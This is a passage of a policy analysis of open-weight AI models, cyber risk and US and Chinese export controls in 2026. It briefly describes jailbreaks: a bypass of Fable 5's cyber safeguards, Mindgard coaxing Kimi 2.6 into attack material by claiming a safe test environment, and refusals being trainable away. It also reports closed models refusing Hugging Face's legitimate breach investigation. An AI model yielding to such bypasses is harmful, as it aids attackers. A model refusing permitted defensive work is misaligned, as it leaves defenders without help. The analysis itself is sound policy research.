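ARTEX can also work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the group could have replaced DeepSeek, though it might have had to get around more refusals. ARTEX was as hard to recall as a set of weights. Its developer withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies kept circulating, including a commercial edition. In 2024, Fang and colleagues had withheld the instructions that made their hacking agent work. By 2026, people could download a much more elaborate hacking agent, and rules on model weights would not have covered it.

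### Evidence from defenders

Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in is still the clearest case of defenders needing an open model. Closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked its staff's work, CBS News reports.

This is good evidence that refusals can harm a defender during an attack. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because a closed developer could also have solved the problem by verifying Hugging Face's identity and relaxing its filters. But such checks take time that a company might not have in the middle of an intrusion. No one knows how much longer the investigation would have taken without a model.

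Defenders also use models to find flaws before attackers do. AISI writes that defenders have reported "significant advances in vulnerability discovery" with recent models. AISI's engineers have used closed models to look for mistakes in the setup of their research platform. Ding and Anderson write that Z.AI alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

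Finding a flaw helps only once someone has repaired it and users have installed the repair. The evidence on these later steps is thinner, and public accounts mostly offer general statements or individual examples. A useful figure would be the number of days between discovery and repair across many organisations, before and after they began using AI. A patch already existed at the time of the WannaCry attack, so a model that finds flaws faster would not have helped England's hospitals.

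AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. The gap is four to seven months, which is long enough for a large software company to repair its products, but probably not for every hospital or water company to install the repairs. It also helps only the defenders who are given access by the developers of closed models.

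### Marginal risk without a comparison group

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes it hard to argue that open models are useless to attackers, as one still could after the tests of early 2024. Whether publishing the weights increased the risk still depends on the baseline used for comparison.

AI appears to add risk beyond that of ordinary hacking tools. TeamT5 reported that state-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing work to AI. Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike says has been active since 2021, attacked new kinds of target in the first campaign in which CrowdStrike saw it use AI. Both findings compare activity before and after the groups began using AI, so other changes, such as new orders from their superiors or more staff, could explain part of the increase. Still, the rate of commands in the Vapor Panda campaign would be difficult to reach by hand.

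There is much less evidence that open models help attackers more than closed models do. Li's remark that Western models take more effort to bypass suggests that an open model saves attackers some work, but other groups used Claude and ChatGPT successfully, so the extra effort does not always stop them. Estimating the difference would require knowing what Vapor Panda would have done if DeepSeek had never published a model. It might have paid for a hosted Chinese model with the same weak safeguards, in which case the published weights added almost nothing, or it might have attacked 50 organisations instead of 200.

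Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts this argument. It is a reasonable answer to the most alarming predictions about closed models, but it applies less well to open ones, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and could close accounts. By the time of the July tests, nobody had published the weights of a model as capable as either one.

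None of these reports describes losses near SB 1047's $500 million threshold, let alone SB 53's $1 billion, partly because several of them concern espionage. Reading a foreign ministry's email can seriously harm a country without destroying any property, so the harm would not count toward a threshold set in dollars.

The results for successive open models also show the "boiling frog" problem. The best open model's average on the simulated attack rose from step 11 with GLM-5.2 in June to step 17 with Kimi K3 in July. Both developers could have defended their releases by pointing out, accurately, that much stronger closed models were on sale.

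A trial could answer some of this. Researchers could recruit people of similar skill and ask them to break into the same cyber range, some with an open model, some with a closed model with its safeguards on, and some with ordinary tools. AISI and CAISI already have the ranges and access to the models, but their published tests measured models working alone, as Fang and colleagues did in 2024. The results would age quickly, though, because on AISI's estimates the length of task a model can handle doubles in less time than most governments take to write a rule.

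## US limits on access to closed models, April to October 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. No law, including California's SB 53, required this. By August the federal government had barred Anthropic from providing two later models to foreign users, asked OpenAI to delay one of its models, and written a framework for testing such models before release. All of these measures applied to closed models.

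AISI's tests that month supported Anthropic's claim that its model was dangerous, though Anthropic had something to gain from the claim, since calling a model too good at hacking to sell also makes it look impressive. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, treats the April announcement as the start of the process that led to President Trump's executive order in June.

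### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

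Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

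The order tells officials to test only cyber abilities, whereas Biden's 2023 order listed cyber among several dangers. The new threshold depends on a model's ability, not its size, which answers one of Governor Newsom's complaints about SB 1047. But because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't judge whether officials have set it sensibly.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Publication" would ordinarily include publishing weights.

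The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. It also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order cites no incident, test result or estimate of damage, and says only that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

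### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power against two models that Anthropic had released that week. Claude Fable 5 was open to all users, while Claude Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations that Anthropic called Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had blocked Fable 5 from performing cybersecurity tasks.

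At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times. The requirement covered customers abroad, foreign nationals living in the United States, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

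Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies the two powers he cited:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
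2. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and Commerce declined to comment. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received no specific details of the security concern.

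### The evidence as reported

The public knows the government's reasons only through the press and Anthropic. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, writes that the method gave access to unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding zero-day flaws and writing working exploits.

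Anthropic gave a much milder account, saying the method was narrow and did not work universally. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026), a second-hand summary of the company's position, adds that the flaws found were minor and already known, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

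Anthropic was defending its own products, and it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing weeks earlier. It was also fighting the Defense Department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". Conner thinks this dispute gives people reason to doubt the government's motives, but he accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

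Both accounts of the bypass could be true. A researcher might get past the safeguards, ask the model to examine a few programs, and find only minor flaws. That wouldn't show what a skilled attacker could do with the same bypass in a month, especially if it gave access to abilities close to those of Mythos 5.

Anthropic's point about other models is an argument about marginal risk. GPT-5.5's test scores were close to those of Mythos Preview, which gave the argument some support, but Mythos 5 was newer than either model and GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards. A fair test would compare Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, against rival models that attackers could use. Lutnick's letter did not include this comparison. More than 80 security experts also signed a letter about the directive, but the number of signatures cannot replace such a test.

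### Exemption, reversal and a staged release

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Lutnick's letter did not ease the controls on Fable 5.

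Mythos 5, which did not have the cyber block, came back before Fable 5, which did. The order is understandable because Anthropic and the government knew who was using Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to the public and its safety depended on safeguards that somebody had just bypassed. The Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

OpenAI accepted a delay to GPT-5.6 without receiving a directive. On 26 June, at the government's request, it previewed the model to a small group of partners after telling officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Conner cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the model "the green light" for a broad launch.

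The delay lasted about 12 days, perhaps long enough for a few partners to fix urgent flaws. The geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits like these could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

In his letter, Lutnick treated remote use of a model as an export, even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The 2025 Diffusion Rule had not done this, and the directive's reversal did not settle whether remote use legally counts as an export.

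Lutnick's letter covered both a user in Toronto who queries Fable 5 on a server in Virginia and a Canadian who does so from Chicago. In the first case, the answer crosses the border but the model stays in Virginia. In the second, nothing needs to cross a border, but the letter still applied because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export".

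Mayer Brown sets out several objections:

- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on these opinions, which are still on the bureau's website.
- A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that its supporters think it lacks the power now.
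- The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify that item.
- The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the directive covered every foreign person in the world.

The last objection seems the strongest. If the danger was Chinese or Russian military intelligence, a ban on serving a Canadian law firm needs a separate explanation. The argument based on the pending bill is weaker, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that an agency may already have.

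The government could reply that older cloud software did not write exploits on request. Reddie explains that, under the logic of a deemed export, giving someone access to an AI capability is like giving them controlled technical knowledge. That comparison is more persuasive when the model supplies a working attack than when it checks a spreadsheet. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, and it suggests a narrower reading in which the bureau was concerned only with what the models could produce.

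Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce has since lifted the requirement, so a court may see less need to decide the question. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could instead publish a control based on technical criteria, so that every developer would know which abilities worried the government.

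### The framework of August

An official confirmed that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not say what it contained (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August, and people briefed on the meetings described the framework to Axios. It applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national security risk", but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees may use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they would release. Cyber test results from an early version could be out of date by launch.

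Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the testing concerns cyber capabilities and applies only to closed American models. It expects the framework to cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The order did not exclude open-weight models, but the framework does, and it says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Testing before release is arguably most useful for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them once released. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exclusion could become harder to defend as open models approach the cyber capabilities of closed ones.

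According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller and open-source labs feared that the framework would entrench closed models that customers saw as "government-approved". Because open models are excluded from the review, their developers avoid it but cannot offer buyers whatever reassurance it gives.

Most of what the public knows about the framework still comes from these briefings. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. They include a seven-page "Voluntary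 AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

One of the exemptions the government claimed for that document protects classified information. In August, a White House official defended the secrecy, telling Axios that officials needn't broadcast something just because it was unclassified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

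Six companies have signed a separate accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These commitments do not limit who may obtain a model.

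### Keeping models from British testers

The limits also affected the UK government. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and no organisation outside the United States had access. As a result, the UK's AISI was unable for the first time to test an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quoted a US official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it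 had not lost all access.

The request could make the debate over open weights harder to settle, because AISI has to test both open and closed models to estimate how far the open ones trail. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had also published such comparisons. It has since stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre, since renamed, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

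### Licensing in fact

Conner (2026) called these arrangements a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article published on 13 October. He asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He made the case more fully in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, where he argued that the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, and that no company could treat a government request as optional after the directive to Anthropic.

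The order bans mandatory licensing, and a developer who skipped the voluntary review would not break the order. Conner calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of that ban. Read strictly, however, the ban in section 3(c) applies only to that section, so it does not limit Commerce's export powers. That reading probably helps Conner's wider argument, because a company that declines the voluntary review can still receive a compulsory letter. Xinhua reports that some people in the industry saw a risk in releasing a model without the review.

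But evidence that this works as a standing system is still limited. The GPT-5.6 delay came before the framework, and OpenAI called the delay a "short-term step". The secrecy makes it hard to know whether officials have since held back a model that a developer wanted to release.

A formal licensing system would at least give developers published criteria and a way to appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

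### Restricting the models that developers could monitor

In the spring and summer of 2026, the strictest US control applied to models that their developer could still monitor, repair and withdraw. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, which no publisher of open weights could have done. Reddie finds it ironic that open-weight models have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

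The government's best defence is that the closed models were also the most capable, so restricting Mythos 5 withheld something attackers could not download elsewhere. This defence is weaker for Fable 5, because the danger depended on a bypass that Anthropic might have been able to fix without taking the service offline. The shutdown also took both models away from defenders, ten days after Trump ordered agencies to help hospitals and banks obtain such tools.

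The rules may also affect how developers release their models. A company that offers a leading model as a hosted service faces a month of government testing and possibly another letter from Commerce, while a company that publishes the weights of an equally capable model is outside the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to publish the weights of their most valuable models to avoid a review, but the difference could sway a smaller developer already considering open weights.

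## The dispute over open weights in the United States and China, July to December 2026

While US agencies were still writing their framework for testing closed models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to closed models in capability. Gupta's *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter* dates the launch to mid-July 2026 and puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, larger than any earlier open-weight model. British and American government testers found it capable at hacking, though less capable than the best closed models.

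Much of the alarm in the United States was economic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the alarm to Kimi K3 approaching the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. By about 20 July, the press was reporting that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

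On 24 July, a group of mostly American companies published a joint letter defending open weights. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 signatories three days later. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 250, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they opposed a prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and defenders therefore need models "with comparable capabilities" to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that closed models can be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

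This argument supports giving defenders strong models, but not necessarily publishing the weights. Anthropic, for example, had given Mythos 5 to approved organisations without publishing it. Open models have the advantage that defenders can use them without permission, as Hugging Face did that month when closed models refused to help with its investigation. Attackers can do the same, so the argument for open weights depends on defenders gaining more from open access than attackers do. The signatories' only evidence for this was a comparison with open-source software, which many people inspect and repair.

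They also asked for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". This resembles NTIA's 2024 position and has the same weakness, because proof of harm may come only after a model's weights are released.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic (2026), after critics accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought open models might be riskier than closed ones, but argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not reduce this risk, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

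Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of a capable model that might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, when producing and distributing a defence would take years.

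Cyberattacks are less lopsided than this because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, though hospitals and other organizations that are slow to install fixes stay exposed for longer.

Amodei proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. His main disagreement with the signatories was about when to restrict a model. They also favoured evaluation, but they wanted restrictions to follow demonstrated harm, while he wanted test results before anyone could download the model. He did not say what result should stop a release. He acknowledged that the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

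Both sides had money at stake. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power, and the delivery company DoorDash was using Kimi for some internal tasks. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheaper Chinese ones were winning American customers. Amodei opposed a ban, but his other two proposals, tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, because most of its business is also in closed models.

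### What China proposed in October

The Chinese government also had doubts about open weights. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. Open releases had brought Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill abroad. Webster doubted that fear of political dissent would lead officials to end them, because the state already monitors its own internet closely. He thought a cyber threat to Chinese interests might persuade them to, but evidently had not yet.

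Chinese regulators were already considering export controls, and officials were asking companies for their views, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, which relays a Financial Times report from July.

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft, Announcement No. 48 of 2026. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), printed the Commerce Ministry's explanation in full. Two of the items it names deal directly with hacking:

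- The draft would ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Mutating malware means rewriting it so that security software no longer recognises it.
- The draft would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, because defenders constantly need to find flaws and have much less need for malware that disguises itself. Most of the laws discussed earlier treat offensive cyber capability as a single category or regulate only the harm it causes.

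The ministry said technologies such as AI malware generators could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, or to get around national security defences. It warned that they could endanger China and other countries if obtained by "non-state actors or malicious entities", as translated in *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Ding and Anderson describe this part of the draft as a ban on tools capable of such attacks.

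The draft also contains similar-sounding bans that would instead protect Chinese secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and government. These bans would apply even to an agent that was useless for hacking.

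A separate item would require a licence for the weights and core technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft, sets out three thresholds, any of which would be enough:

1. Training used at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order and SB 53. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
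2. The model has at least two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models had passed this mark.
3. The model has "global leading" capability, meaning that it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or number of requests.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says this item covers a model only if it was also trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. ChinaTalk does not mention this condition. If it applies, a developer could avoid the control by keeping such data out of training.

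None of the three thresholds measures hacking ability directly. A model that ranked in the top ten on a hacking test might qualify for its specialised skills, but a harmless model might also qualify because it was very popular. ChinaTalk says the rules on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, while those on cyber capabilities mainly protect state security. It also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property matters to national security, so Chinese officials may not see these as separate aims.

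The Commerce Ministry said it had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies, but it cited no attack, test or estimate of damage in its explanation. The largest known campaign using a Chinese open-weight model cannot have prompted the draft, because CrowdStrike says the campaign began on 17 October, the day after the draft came out.

### Whether publishing weights would count as an export

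The ministry treats the open-source release of AI technology as a technology export. If a model needs a licence, the rules would grant one automatically, and the ministry says the release could generally go ahead as soon as the developer reports it.

| What a Chinese developer does with the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use it through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export |
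| Runs it on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, which could receive an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights | An export that would receive an automatic licence |
| Passes on technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

A developer that sold one copy of a covered model to a bank in Brazil, to run on the bank's own machines, would need an ordinary licence, and officials could ask who the customer was. If the developer published the same file for the whole world, approval would be automatic. To reduce cyber risk, publication should face the stricter check, because the developer knows the bank but does not know who downloads a public file. The difference makes more sense if the aim is to control valuable private deals without losing the influence that open models bring. Biden's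 Diffusion Rule had a similar gap.

The draft also differs from the directive US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic in June, which treated remote use of a hosted model as an export. China's ministry says the controls on models do not cover serving foreign customers through an app or API, because the core question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. This is closer to the older American position on cloud software.

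It is less clear how the ban on malicious-code technology would affect open releases. Automatic licences cover only restricted technology, so a developer presumably could not use one to publish prohibited technology. The ban would not affect a general model such as Kimi K3 if it covers only tools built to produce malware. If it also covers general models that can write malware when asked, it might apply to almost any strong coding model. The ministry's statement that most AI technology could still be exported freely suggests the narrower reading.

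The ban and the licence rules were still proposals in mid-November. The public could comment until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), and Ding and Anderson still described the list as a draft on 17 November.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies before they begin, and to register any already under way. Developers decide whether their technology is on the list. Registration applies when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks officials are using it to gather data before they settle the final rules.

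Registration has not stopped open releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a 22 October post from a social media account of China's state broadcaster. According to the post, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. A state broadcaster has reason to present the system as easy to comply with, so the post is weak evidence of how smoothly registration went, but better evidence that officials expect developers to register before publishing.

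Registration gives the Chinese government some notice of an open release. The US government has no equivalent way to get notice because its framework excludes open models. But according to ChinaTalk, the Chinese registration form covers matters such as the recipient, the intended use and the level of secrecy, so officials would not learn from it how well a model can hack.

### What Chinese developers changed

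In November, Ding and Anderson reported that leading Chinese developers were reducing the offensive abilities of their new models. The table lists those changes alongside the releases by DeepSeek and MiniMax.

| Developer | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, then published the weights | August |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax | Registered, then completed open-source releases | By 22 October |
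| Tencent | Reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release | November |
| Moonshot AI | Reduced the offensive ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | By mid-November |
| Alibaba | Unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without its weights | By mid-November |

The draft probably had some influence on the later changes, but the link is uncertain. Z.ai acted two months before the draft appeared. Regulators had been consulting companies since at least July, though, so some developers may have known roughly what the draft would contain.

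Alibaba's decision is the hardest to attribute to the draft. Publishing the weights would have qualified for an automatic licence, and other developers had just registered and published. Alibaba may have wanted to avoid uncertainty while the rules were unsettled, or it may have wanted customers to pay for its hosted service. Alibaba sells cloud services, and charging for access to a model is harder when rivals can host the same weights.

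Tencent's reason, given by its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". He did not mention export law. He may have been sincere, but a company preparing for a new rule might also say this. Developers had more reason for caution after news of the October attacks that used DeepSeek's model, and after China's main economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI.

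How the developers reduced these abilities also matters, and Ding and Anderson give no test scores from before and after. If Moonshot mainly trained Kimi K3.1 Pro to refuse hacking requests, anyone with the weights could easily undo this. Refusals can also fail without any change to the weights. CBS News reported that the security firm Mindgard got an earlier model, Kimi 2.6, to produce material on cyberattacks and weapons by telling it that it was running in a safe test environment.

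Removing offensive material from the training data lasts longer. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, called it a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". But Ding and Anderson also describe the new models as better at defence, which draws on much of the same knowledge. Independent tests like those AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3 would show how much hacking ability the models had lost.

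### The House report and the disclosure plan

In the United States, the dispute over open weights came to focus mainly on Chinese models. Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report in November after a seven-month investigation of three American companies. Airbnb used an Alibaba model for customer support, Anysphere had built the main model for its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model, and DoorDash had approved several Chinese models for its operations.

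The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak describes the report and its 12 recommendations, which respond to several different worries:

- **Security of American systems.** Ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Set standards for identifying where models come from, and create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.
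- **Knowledge of attacks.** Let CISA coordinate reports of AI-related cyber incidents, set up an independent board to investigate serious ones, and improve the sharing of intelligence on AI threats.
- **Dependence on China.** Start a national initiative to develop American open-weight models and make trusted American technology easier to obtain abroad.
- **Copying.** Act against unauthorised extraction of American models' abilities and look more closely at American companies that sell training data to Chinese developers.

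None of these proposals would prevent anyone from publishing weights. The chairmen wanted more American open-weight models. They thought American companies were choosing Chinese models partly because no American open model matched them on price and performance. Congress had enacted none of the recommendations when the report appeared.

The report's evidence of cyber risk is weak. The chairmen did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. Their warning that future models might acquire functions that ordinary security tests miss is plausible, but it is a forecast. The committees received classified briefings, so they may know more than they published. CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than American ones is better public evidence for keeping them out of sensitive systems.

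As with CAISI's tests, even strong evidence that a model endangers its users would not show that open weights help attackers. A ban on using Chinese models protects American companies and agencies from hidden flaws, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the same weights to attack a hospital. The recommendations on incident reporting come closest to addressing such attackers, because the reports might show how often they use open models.

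Dependence on Chinese models more directly explains the disclosure plan the administration was considering. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, says that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

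A public notice on Airbnb's website might embarrass the company, but it would do little for security. The proposed bill of materials would do more, because a company that knows which models its products contain can find and replace one when somebody discovers a flaw in it.

Copying has a somewhat stronger link to cyber risk. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, despite the limits on chip sales. If so, it shortens the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous ability appears in an open model. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were extracting abilities from American models on a large scale, and linked this to the growing speed and scale of AI-assisted intrusions. But the threatened sanctions were for theft of intellectual property, so they would apply only to copied models, regardless of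 how good those models were at hacking.

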